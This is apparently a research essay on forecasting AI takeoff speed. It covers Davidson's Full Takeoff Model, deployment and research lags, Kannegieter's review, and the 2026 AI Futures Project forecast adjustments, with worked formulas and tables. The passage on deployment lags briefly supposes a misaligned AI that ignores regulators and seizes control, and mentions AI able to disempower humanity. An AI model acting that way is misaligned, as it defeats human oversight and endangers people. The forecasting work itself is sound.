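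Testing has its largest effect on the fastest takeoffs. If every takeoff in Davidson's main simulation included an extra three-month wait, the median would rise only from 2.9 years to about 3.1. But the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year would fall from 15% to about 9%, because only takeoffs that originally lasted less than nine months would still finish within a year. Davidson's own adjustment for delays covers routine testing and gradual release, but not a deliberate pause, such as holding back a system for more than six months for fear of a catastrophe.

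### Capability and impact on one timeline

Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033, and that companies take three years to put the 2030 AI to work but only one year for the 2033 AI. AI would then be doing 20% of the tasks in 2033 and all of them in 2034.

| Start | End | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do 20% of tasks (2030) | AI could do all tasks (2033) | 3 years |
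| AI does 20% of tasks (2033) | AI does all tasks (2034) | 1 year |
| AI does 20% of tasks (2033) | AI could do all tasks (2033) | 0 years |

The first row is a capabilities takeoff and the second an impact takeoff. If $T$ is the length of the capabilities takeoff, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lags for early and late AI, then

$$\text{impact takeoff} = T + L_2 - L_1$$

If the lag between an AI capability and its impact stays the same as AI improves, the impact takeoff is as fast as the capabilities takeoff, however long the lag is. The impact takeoff is faster if the lag shrinks and slower if it grows.

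A modeller who draws $T$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ at random has to check for impossible results. If $T$ is one year, $L_1$ is five and $L_2$ is one, the formula gives an impact takeoff of minus three years, which would mean that AI did all tasks before it did 20% of them. In reality, the later AI would take over the first 20% along with everything else, so the impact takeoff would be close to zero.

The last row of the table mixes the two kinds of measure, and its length, $T - L_1$, can be negative without contradiction. In this example, a government that waited for AI to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work before preparing for AI that could do all of it would have no time left. Davidson expects the time from AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the world economy to AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than the FTM predicts, and quite possibly negative.

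Davidson's percentiles give a rough idea of how often full capability would come before the early impact, if the lag for early AI were the same in every run and did not slow research:

| Lag for early AI | Share of simulated takeoffs in which AI could do all tasks before it actually does 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 15% |
| 3 years | about 50% |
| 10 years | about 85% |

Each share is the probability that a capabilities takeoff lasts less than the lag. In the January 2023 post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave a much lower probability, 15%, to the related event that AI capable of disempowering humanity arrives before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the economy. That economic threshold is easier to reach, since it corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of tasks, and probably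 more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. He also noted that people will be trying to make money from AI and to stop it from taking over.

### Will the lag shrink or grow?

The example assumes that late AI spreads faster than early AI. The same post predicts the opposite, at least if developers succeed in making AI do what people want. It forecasts a capabilities takeoff of about three years, but about ten years from AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks to AI doing more than 95%. If we ignore the difference between 95% and 100%, the formula implies that the lag for late AI would be about seven years longer than for early AI.

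That is plausible if the last tasks are the ones people least want to give up. Computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect economic growth. Workers and organisations that expect AI to replace them will try to block it, and many people would refuse to let AI run a government even with strong evidence that it was safe. A commenter on a review of Davidson's work adds that companies with new factories and equipment will lobby to keep AI from making those assets obsolete, and that displaced workers may join them.

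The lag could also shrink. An AI company may prefer to use its best system for research and start selling it only once research benefits less. The economy would then get superhuman AI without having used much of the weaker AI that came before. Superhuman AI might also remove obstacles, for example by honestly persuading regulators to let it work on cures for diseases. A hostile AI could ignore regulators. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* therefore predicts that impact takeoff will be faster than capabilities takeoff if developers fail to align AI, because people's decisions would limit its effects until it seized control.

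Training people is another source of lag that AI might avoid. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues that teaching many people a new skill takes a long time, but developers would have to teach AI the skill only once for all ten million copies to have it. The commenter still expects some lag, and sympathises with the essay's view that it will probably be more than a year.

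Physical work could keep the late lag long regardless of what people decide. Davidson's measure counts only cognitive tasks, so AI could reach the 100% mark before anyone has built the robots and factories needed to act on its plans. *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might increase world output by much less than a factor of two, because more thinking can't replace the materials needed to build a house.

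An impact takeoff may also never end if its end point is AI doing 100% of tasks. If doctors' associations or voters permanently reserve some jobs for people, AI will never do every task, even if it could. A modeller can avoid this problem by choosing a lower end point, as Davidson did with 95%, or by measuring economic growth instead.

### The delay already inside "readily"

The FTM's definitions already include part of the deployment lag, because an AI can "readily" perform a task only if organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. An AI that could do a fifth of all tasks only after a decade of reorganisation would not meet the 20% threshold.

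This narrows the gap. Suppose that in 2030 AI can do 20% of tasks, but only after companies spend three years rearranging their work. By 2032 AI needs only one year of rearranging to do those tasks, and in 2035 it can readily do everything. Takeoff would last five years if it started in 2030, but by Davidson's definition it starts in 2032 and lasts three. The definition delays the end of takeoff less than the start, because an AI that can do a whole job can replace a person without much reorganisation.

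How much the rule narrows the gap depends on how long takeoff lasts. Davidson estimates that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people worked on farms. The machines they used came nowhere near automating the rest, but people had centuries to reorganise work around these simple machines. If takeoff lasts only a few years, companies won't have time for that, so partial automation won't happen until AI can fit into existing jobs.

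The definition sets the necessary lag, but the actual lag may be much longer because organisations have other priorities. Better AI could then shorten the actual lag towards the necessary one. A modeller who adds a deployment lag to the FTM should therefore measure it from the date when AI could readily do the task. Historical lags for earlier technologies are often measured from the first working version, so adding them in full would count years of reorganisation twice.

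### A lag inside AI research

Of all the delays, a lag in using AI for AI research has the clearest effect on capabilities takeoff, because it weakens the feedback loop. In the FTM's own runs, the best-guess takeoff lasts about 5 years if AI helps as soon as it can, and about 12 years if nobody uses AI for anything except demonstrations. If a lag only postpones AI's help, takeoff should last roughly between 5 and 12 years.

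The earlier derivation of the effect of automation can fill in the middle. Progress there moved at a speed of $1/u$, where $u$ is the part of the journey still to go. With a lag of $L$ years, researchers are using the AI of $L$ years ago, so the speed depends on how far AI had got by then:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\frac{1}{15\,u(t-L)}$$

The 15 sets the scale, because a journey whose last 80% takes 12 years without AI takes 15 years in all. Solving the equation numerically from $u=1$, with no help from AI before that point, gives these takeoff times:

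| Lag before researchers use new AI | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 years |
| 1 year | 6.3 years |
| 2 years | 7.3 years |
| 3 years | 8.1 years |
| They never use it | 12 years |

A one-year lag adds 1.5 years to the takeoff, because each late improvement also delays the ones that build on it. About 1.1 of those years come after AI has passed the halfway mark, when it is improving so quickly that last year's version is far behind. Each further year of lag adds less than the first.

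The 12-year maximum is approximate. The ratio between the runs with and without automation varies from 1.7 to 4.5 across Davidson's scenarios, so the limit depends on the other inputs. The run without automation also removes AI's effect on the wider economy, which a lag in research would not remove. Some delays would slow human researchers too. If developers had to spend years collecting data for each new system, takeoff could last longer than 12 years even with AI's help.

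The lags inside AI companies are probably short. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* predicts that AI's impact on AI research will follow its capabilities fairly closely, because AI research is less regulated and companies gain a lot from using their own systems. A short lag doesn't guarantee a large speed-up, though, because a shortage of computing power for experiments can hold back research even when AI does all the coding.

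### Workers who stay where they are

The FTM assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over immediately start on the tasks that remain. The formula for the boost from automation shows how much depends on this. If AI has automated a share $x$ of the tasks and nobody moves, each human task keeps its original number of workers instead of getting $1/(1-x)$ times as many. The boost is then smaller by exactly that factor. With Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for $\rho$, the ranges are:

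| Share of tasks AI has automated | Boost if workers move freely | Boost if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 to 1.95 times | 1 to 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 to 8 times | 1 to 4 times |
| 75% | 4 to 64 times | 1 to 16 times |

The lower end of each range is the case where AI produces only as much as the people it replaces. If those people don't move to other work, society gains no output.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, lets users choose between these two extremes. By default, workers move freely, which *GATE* describes as a relatively aggressive assumption. The alternative assumes each person can only ever do one task, so automating that task puts them out of work permanently. The model has no intermediate setting for workers who retrain, search for a job or move to another city, although it cites a large literature that usually finds substantial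 obstacles to moving between occupations, industries and regions.

Workers can probably move between tasks more freely in AI research than in the economy as a whole. Davidson notes that the difficulty of moving workers is a serious problem if AI takes over entire jobs, but less so if it takes over parts of them. A researcher who no longer has to write code can spend the afternoon planning experiments, but a translator who loses all paid work can't start designing chips the next day.

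*GATE* also makes rapid investment more expensive. To add $I$ to a capital stock of $K$ in a year, the economy has to spend

$$I + \frac{a\,I^2}{2K}$$

where $a$ is a number of years that sets how severe the penalty is. If $a$ is two years, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 10% more than the equipment itself, and expanding it by 50% costs 50% more. A similar penalty applies to computing hardware. This is an improvement on the FTM's fixed growth rates, because investors can still build quickly if the reward justifies the cost.

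But the penalty slows only the construction of factories and data centres. *GATE*, like the FTM, has no deployment lag, so anyone who wants to study such lags would have to add them. It also leaves out the supply of data and any laws that might reserve work for human lawyers or judges. It assumes a single planner who acts for everyone's benefit, so no company holds back a system to gain an advantage.

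### Data and construction

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* makes five arguments for later dates than the FTM gives, and the first concerns data. AI-generated text is filling the internet, which could make models trained on it worse. Copyright owners are suing AI companies, and publishers are withdrawing their material. Much expert knowledge has never been written down, and professions with strong unions or associations may refuse to let developers train on their work. The American Medical Association, for instance, has often succeeded in blocking reforms, and healthcare makes up 18% of the US economy.

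The evidence so far counts against the strongest version of this argument. Kannegieter cites a 2022 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026, though it assumed no major improvement in how efficiently AI uses data. Since then, progress on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has sped up. The argument is more convincing for work that leaves few records or requires a body. *GATE* makes the same distinction, noting that data from physical experiments can be especially costly.

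Construction time is easier to put into a model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how larger projects take longer to go from planning an AI model to deploying it. Developers once rented small amounts of computing power. By the 2020s they were negotiating for tens of thousands of chips, and larger projects need new data centres and chip factories. Investors may also prefer to scale up in tenfold steps and decide after each one whether to continue.

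In the FTM's best-guess case, spending on the largest training run at first grows by 97% a year, or tenfold every 2.4 years. If each tenfold step took three years and the next could not start until it was finished, spending would grow by 77% a year instead, and the total growth of effective compute would fall from 0.66 to 0.57 OOMs a year. The delay is modest but would be larger in the model's fastest runs, which rely on putting more of the world's chips into one training run almost at once.

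Technical limits could add to these delays. *GATE* cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Davidson's thresholds of 10³² and 10³⁶ are higher, but they are in effective FLOP, and better algorithms reduce the number of actual operations a training run needs to reach them.

### Later dates and longer takeoffs

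Kannegieter's other four arguments are mostly about when full automation arrives. A delay before AI reaches the 20% threshold postpones full automation without lengthening takeoff, so a modeller has to estimate when each obstacle would occur.

The second argument was that AI of the kind that existed in 2020 could not reason abstractly, however much computing power developers gave it, so automation would have to wait for new discoveries. Companies would also not trust such AI with tasks where a single error could be disastrous. The evidence about reasoning is out of date. Kannegieter cites a best score of 31% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that tests abstract reasoning, but OpenAI's o3 scored more than 75% on the same test in December 2024. The point about trust still applies to deployment, since a hospital or bank may want a much lower error rate than a test can demonstrate.

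The third argument is that automation will add less to economic output than the FTM predicts. If a bank replaces a trader who earns $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000 with a program that brings in $140,000 and needs no salary, the bank gains but total output falls. However, Davidson's definition of automation also requires AI to produce more than people did before, which this program does not. The bank could also run a second copy of the program. Kannegieter's point about displaced workers is better supported. One study in the review, by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), found that each additional robot per thousand US workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points.

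Fourth, the FTM may underestimate how much researchers get in each other's way. Its default exponent of 0.7 means that doubling research effort speeds up progress by 62%. The review argues for a value nearer 0.1, based on Besiroglu's estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. At 0.1, doubling effort speeds up progress by only 7%. Using the lower value delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the model's best-guess settings. A commenter found that it adds two years with aggressive settings and three with their own settings.

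This argument affects the length of takeoff as well as its date. With an exponent of 0.1, even AI that multiplied research effort by ten would speed up progress by only 26%, so the feedback loop would almost disappear. But the same commenter doubts that the penalty should apply to AI that helps existing researchers work faster. If AI writes the code and the same people complete twice as many projects, the number of researchers competing for the same ideas stays the same.

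The last argument concerns Taiwan, where TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimates that a Chinese invasion would set chip technology back by about 20 months, and cites prediction markets giving a 30% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2030. If the invasion only stopped chips from improving for 20 months at the start of a best-guess takeoff, effective compute would end up 0.17 OOMs behind, which would take three months to make up. Losing most of the supply of new chips would be far worse, because growth in spending on the largest run depends on having chips to buy. A simulation could include this as a small yearly chance of a long interruption, as with the stalls discussed earlier.

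### What adoption surveys can show

A modeller looking for evidence about deployment lags might start with surveys of AI use. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and the polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use it at work. Software firms and publishers report more use than firms in most other industries.

The two kinds of survey can give very different results. A business survey can count a corner shop and a company with 50,000 employees equally, and some employees may use AI without their employer's knowledge. Neither survey measures how many tasks AI does. A daily user might have AI polish an email every morning or do most of their job.

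Other surveys, such as those by the consultancy McKinsey, ask companies whether AI has affected their profits. The answers are weak evidence about productivity, because the share of companies reporting an effect doesn't measure its size, and competition can lead companies to pass savings from AI on to customers. All these surveys also rely on what people report about their own AI use or company.

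Following a product through successive stages of production would be more informative. Suppose AI raised the amount of code programmers write by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

The gap between 180% and 30% would look like a deployment lag, but a bottleneck could produce it with no lag at all. In the FTM's equation, with $\rho$ at −0.5, multiplying output on a share $x$ of the tasks by 2.8 raises total output by 30% if

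$$\left(2.8^{-0.5}\,x + 1 - x\right)^{-2} = 1.3$$

which gives an $x$ of about 0.3. The result is therefore what the model would predict if coding made up some 30% of the work of releasing software, and people still had to do the design, testing and review. Some of the extra code might also be of little value, or lead to releases later.

Evidence of this kind would be directly relevant to AI research, where coding is also one part of the work. But releasing an app is different from discovering a better algorithm, and measurements of speed-ups inside AI companies are more useful for a takeoff model. The higher rate of adoption among software firms fits the view that lags are shorter in AI companies, but many software firms don't develop AI. General surveys of businesses or employees are relevant only to the wider economy.

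None of these surveys can measure the lag, because that would require knowing how much of the work AI could readily do. Davidson faced the same problem in 2023 and inferred AI's abilities from its low revenues, which is why the simulation discards runs in which AI could already do a noticeable share of the world's work. That inference is safe only if businesses start using AI for a task soon after it becomes able to do it. If the lag is several years, low revenues are weak evidence of what AI can currently do, and the simulation is discarding runs that may be realistic. Those are mainly runs with wide gaps, and removing them shortens the median takeoff by about a year. A modeller who adds a long deployment lag should therefore also loosen this check. Loosening it would make capabilities takeoff slower even if AI companies immediately used every new system in their own research.

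## Turning the simulated odds into a stated forecast

The Full Takeoff Model leaves out sudden jumps, which would shorten takeoff, and most delays, which would usually lengthen it. Open Philanthropy's report therefore gives both the simulated percentiles and Davidson's own, which allow for these omissions. Forecasters call the second set an all-things-considered forecast. Davidson estimated it by eye and described his probabilities as "still massively in flux".

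He raised the simulated probability of a takeoff in under a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because a jump could carry AI across even a wide gap. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general, to allow for slow adoption of AI in AI research, workers who take time to change tasks, and chores such as gathering data. The table gives takeoff length in years before and after these changes.

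| Percentile | Economy, simulated | Economy, stated | Research, simulated | Research, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

The median for the economy hardly moves, but the distribution widens in both directions. Interpolated on a logarithmic scale, the probability of a takeoff in under a year rises from about 15% to 25%, and that of one longer than ten years rises from about 15% to 20%. The probability of a takeoff lasting one to ten years falls from 70% to 55%.

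### Reconstructing the adjustment

Two short steps come close to Davidson's stated forecast. The first multiplies the length of every simulated takeoff by 1.3. The second replaces a share $w$ of the runs with takeoffs that a jump completes within a year. For any length $t$ of at least a year, the adjusted probability is

$$P(\text{takeoff} \le t) = w + (1-w)\,P_{\text{sim}}\!\left(\text{takeoff} \le \frac{t}{1.3}\right)$$

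Stretching the runs makes very fast takeoffs rarer, because only those that originally took less than 1/1.3 years, or about nine months, still finish within a year. That is about 9.6% of them. The simulated probability of a takeoff in under a year was 15.5% before rounding, and Davidson's ten extra points bring it to 25.5%. So

$$w + (1-w)\times 0.096 = 0.255 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \approx 0.18$$

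The 18% of takeoffs that end in a jump are all short, so they fall below the new median. The other 32% needed to reach 50% must come from the stretched runs. These are 82% of the total, and 32/82 is 39%, so the new median is 1.3 times the simulated 39th percentile of about 2.1 years, or about 2.7 years. In the same way, the new 80th percentile is 1.3 times the simulated 76th (6.6 years), and the new 90th is 1.3 times the simulated 88th (11.2 years).

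| | Simulated | Stretched by 1.3 | Stretched, with 18% jumps | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of under a year | 15% | 10% | 26% | 25% |
| 20th percentile | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Median | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 80th percentile | 7.6 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 20 |

The 20th percentile in the fourth column also assumes that the takeoffs with jumps are spread evenly over the first year.

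The median stays near three years because Davidson's correction for frictions raises it by about a year and his correction for jumps lowers it by about as much. Together, the corrections make a takeoff in under a year over one and a half times as likely in his forecast, which a comparison of the medians alone would not show.

The 18% is surprisingly large, given that Davidson put the probability of a substantial discontinuity around the human range at about 6%. With $w$ at 6%, the probability of a takeoff in under a year would be 15%, the same as its starting value, because the jumps would only make up for the fast runs lost to stretching. Part of the difference may come from smaller jumps, which the 6% doesn't count but which could still complete a takeoff. Davidson may also have thought that frictions would barely affect the fastest runs. If those runs keep their original length, a weight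 of 12% is enough to add the ten points.

The reconstruction also falls short at the slow end. To match the stated percentiles with 18% jumps, the other runs would have to be 1.4 times as long at the median, 1.5 times at the 80th percentile and 1.8 times at the 90th. Frictions may well matter more in slow takeoffs. The gap may also arise because the simulated percentiles exclude takeoffs that don't finish by 2100, a condition that the table of Davidson's beliefs doesn't repeat. The simulated 90th percentile is also slightly uncertain, because the report's text gives it as about 11 years and its table gives 12.5.

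In the research columns, the probability of a takeoff in under a year rises only from 3% to 10%. A jump that completes one takeoff should complete the other, but the research interval usually starts earlier. A jump that comes two years after AI can do a fifth of research tasks would shorten the research takeoff, but not to less than a year.

### Lifland and Kokotajlo shorten the slow takeoffs

When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, Eli Lifland adjusted the results differently. His figures are for the time from the Automated Coder (AC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

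| Time from AC to ASI | Model, Lifland's parameters | Lifland's stated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

Lifland shifted his forecast toward faster takeoffs mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to have an effect than better software does, so they mostly speed up takeoffs that would otherwise be slow. Of the 17 percentage points he took from takeoffs longer than three years, he moved 13 to takeoffs of one to three years and only four to those under a year. He also expected companies with a huge supply of AI labour to switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

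Davidson's slow tail grew and Lifland's shrank largely because their models omit different things. A forecaster therefore can't simply apply an adjustment made for one model to another. The Full Takeoff Model already includes AI's help with chip research and its effect on economic growth, so adding Lifland's correction to it would count those effects twice.

Lifland's adjustment also lowered the median considerably. Only 43% of the model's runs finish within three years, so its median must be higher than that. In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland told Filan (2026) that his own median was two years and his 80th percentile was about ten.

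Daniel Kokotajlo reasoned similarly. He started from the model's output with his own parameters and moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He considered the model the best existing one of an intelligence explosion, but trusted it less on the speed of takeoff than on the date of the Automated Coder, because so few people had studied takeoff. His intuition was that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model on the date and then added a year out of caution.

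Kokotajlo also doubted the model's correlation between early takeoff and fast takeoff. He suspected that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated enormous amounts of computing power by then. If he is right, the simulation produces too many late, slow takeoffs. Changing one parameter's range would not fix that, but a forecaster can allow for it by judgement.

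### What judgement adds and what it hides

Adjusting by eye lets a forecaster use what they know about a model's faults, including faults nobody knows how to put into an equation. It sometimes works well. In 2025 Lifland's model put the superhuman coder in December 2028, but he stated a median of 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. According to the AI Futures Project, he later thought 2030 looked more accurate, and in August 2026 he again set his dates later than the model's, but by a smaller margin.

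This time the surprise shortened Lifland's forecast. In November 2026, he moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. An allowance for unknown mistakes should shift a forecast in one direction only if there is a reason to expect errors in that direction. A model that ignores delays, for example, will tend to predict progress that is too fast, but a general suspicion that something is wrong is a reason to widen the forecast at both ends. Brendan Halstead, who also helped create the model, did roughly this in August. His parameters gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That felt overconfident to him, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

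Nobody else can rerun an adjustment made by eye. Davidson named his two corrections and gave their sizes, which is more than many forecasters do, but they still don't reproduce his 90th percentile. A reader who thinks jumps are half as likely as he does can't work out their own forecast from the stated percentiles. They can with the reconstruction, where setting $w$ to 9% gives a probability of about 18% for a takeoff in under a year.

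A forecaster can also count the same consideration twice. Davidson suspected that the correlations between parameters made extreme takeoffs too common in the simulation, yet his adjustment made them even more common. The adjustment may be right, since jumps and delays are separate from the correlations, but the simulation may already have included part of the extra width.

A less visible kind of double counting can happen when the same person chooses the parameters and adjusts the output. A forecaster who expects a fast takeoff may choose values that slightly favor one, still find the result a little slow, and then shorten the forecast further. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters.

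In August 2026, Kokotajlo used three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on coding time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. They gave similar dates, and he became slightly more confident. But one person chose the parameters for all three and fed them into the same larger model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three models built by different people working independently.

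### Writing the adjustment down

Halstead adjusted takeoff with explicit rules instead of redrawing the curve. They apply to the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

1. Each run gets a maximum length, which is equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. This stands in for the automation of chip design and production.
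2. With a probability of 25%, a run also gets a minimum length of six months, in case research has bottlenecks that the model leaves out.
3. Each run then gets a new weight, so that the dates of the Automated Coder match Halstead's stated forecast.

Because these adjustments are rules, anyone can calculate their effects. A run longer than ten years keeps its length only if it has no maximum, so the first rule cuts the probability of such a takeoff to a quarter of the model's figure. It halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the probability of one longer than three years by a quarter. The second rule cuts the probability of a takeoff in under six months by a quarter. Neither rule changes the probability of a takeoff in under a year, because the lowest maximum is two years and the only minimum is six months.

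As an illustration, applying the first two rules to Lifland's December figures would leave the probability of a takeoff in under a year at 26% and raise the probability of one in under three years from 43% to 57%. Lifland reached 30% and 60% by judgment. The two approaches give similar results here, but a critic of Halstead's approach can ask specifically why the two-year maximum gets a quarter of the weight.

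The third rule matters because the date and speed of takeoff are correlated in the model, where late takeoffs tend to be slow. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the weight of runs in which an Automated Coder arrives before 2030 by 60/70, or 0.86, and roughly doubles the weight of runs in which it arrives after 2035. This makes the forecast takeoff slower overall if the correlation holds, but might make it faster if Kokotajlo's doubt about the correlation is justified.

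A forecaster can also put the missing factor into the model itself. The AI Futures Project added retraining time to its model in August 2026, and takeoff became somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters. Building a factor in shows how it interacts with the rest of the model, which a uniform stretch of 1.3 can't do. A delay for retraining matters far more when software is doubling every few weeks than when it doubles every year. But each addition brings new parameters to guess, and the forecaster has to drop any earlier adjustment for the same factor. It seems best to build in factors that depend on how fast AI is progressing, as retraining does, and to use simple published rules for those that nobody can model in detail, such as jumps.

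Forecasters can also base some of their adjustments on new evidence. In November 2026, METR's estimates implied that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast had given this outcome less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues left the model unchanged and selected the runs that matched this figure. Among those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's whole research staff, was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because runs that match both figures tend to have slower growth than runs that match only the November figure.

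Selecting runs this way changes all the parameters together, which is hard to do by eye. But it keeps only a small, unusual part of the simulation, and if the equations are wrong, those runs may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. The forecasters therefore also used several simple extrapolations, and still had to decide how much weight to give each method. They concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. After reading the same analysis, thezvi put the chance somewhat below 50%.

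### A checklist for published takeoff probabilities

- Find the start and end points, and whether they refer to what AI could do or to what it has actually done. Davidson's 25% and Lifland's 30% are both probabilities of a takeoff in under a year, but they time different periods.
- Check whether the figure is the model's output or the forecaster's stated belief. If both are available, compare them at the fast and slow ends as well as at the median.
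- Look for conditions. Davidson's forecast excludes unusually large deliberate slowdowns. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its forecasters had not settled the question, so part of any change since then may come from the condition.
- Note whose parameters and judgement went in. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives three forecasters' dates for the Automated Coder, based on the same model. Their 90th percentiles are 2030, 2050 and 2070.
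- List what the model omits, then check that the forecaster has allowed for each omission once.
- Don't subtract one median date from another to get the length of takeoff. Lifland told Filan that his median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI that matches top experts were three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.
- Change the most doubtful assumption and see how far the probability moves. In the reconstruction of Davidson's forecast, lowering the weight on jumps from 18% to 6% takes the probability of a takeoff in under a year from 26% to 15%.

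## Testing the models against what has happened

Forecasters can't compare a simulated takeoff with a real one until a real one has finished. But they can check a simulation's assumed growth rates for spending and algorithms against later events, along with how much it implies AI should be speeding up AI research by a given date. They can also look at how far their own forecasts have moved, since a probability that swings widely within a few months was less reliable than it seemed.

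### The Full Takeoff Model's inputs

In Davidson's main simulation from 2023, the median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson assumed, and an updated version of the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The largest training run Davidson knew of in 2022 used about 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP, and his best guess for full automation was 10³⁶, so effective compute had to grow by 11.5 orders of magnitude. Reaching that level in 2032 rather than 2043 raises the required average growth from 0.55 to 1.2 orders of magnitude a year.

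The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough check, because the AI Futures Model now treats equal steps on the index as equal steps in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. If the index's rise of 8 points a year before April 2024 corresponded to Davidson's historical rate of 1 OOM a year, its rise of 15 points a year since then corresponds to about 1.9 OOMs a year. The conversion is crude because reasoning models gained points from a new kind of training. The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) depends on the idea that a single amount of training compute determines capability, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls "increasingly fraught".

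The model's wake-up switch, set at 6% of tasks or about $3 trillion a year, also looks wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue in the $10 billion range, about 0.3% of that. Revenue understates what AI could do, but the huge investments of recent years clearly came before AI reached anything close to $3 trillion a year.

These errors affect the date of takeoff more than its length. If companies put a larger share of the world's chips into their biggest training runs before takeoff, they have less room to raise that share during it. Takeoff then starts earlier but goes more slowly at first.

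Faster algorithmic progress also doesn't show that returns to research, $r$, are higher than Davidson thought. In the best-guess case, research spending grows by 25% a year and software improves by 31%, which gives an $r$ of 1.25. If software turned out to improve by 62% a year, $r$ could be 2.5, or research spending could have grown by 50% with $r$ unchanged. To estimate $r$, a modeller has to measure both software improvement and the growth in research spending.

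### Three updates in one year

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Each revision mixed new evidence with other changes.

| Update | New evidence | New equations | New judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Time horizons growing faster than expected | None of importance | A lower time horizon counts as an Automated Coder |
| August | Surveys of coding speed-up, company revenue, tests of research taste | Two more ways to date the Automated Coder; improvements take effect only after a training run | Weights on the three methods |
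| November | METR's study of Anthropic | None, but a selection of runs that match the study | Weights on several simple extrapolations |

In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements and added new models, and the time horizon seemed to be doubling faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

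A rough calculation separates the effects of the two changes. Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours and each doubling takes 8% less time than the last. The Automated Coder then arrives after about 45 months with Kokotajlo's old values and 30 with his new ones. Changing only the required horizon would bring that date forward by about three months. Most of the shift therefore came from the faster trend, which other people can check, rather than from the required horizon, which he based on his impression of one model.

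The August update did the reverse. It changed much of the method and barely moved the dates. The forecasters' preferred method now starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If $u$ is today's uplift, $u_{AC}$ the uplift at the Automated Coder and $d$ the time in which $u-1$ doubles, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the Automated Coder, with a doubling time of five months. That gives 21 months, or about May 2028.

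The weak point is today's uplift, which should be the easiest number to measure. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave a geometric mean of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound because of an earlier METR experiment, would lengthen it to 44 months. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that such answers can be badly calibrated.

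The August version also corrected an assumption that is becoming a problem for all these models. The old code assumed that people had achieved the current pace of progress without AI. Once AI contributes noticeably, modellers count its help twice if they fit a "human-only" trend to recent data and then add AI's contribution.

### November's surprise

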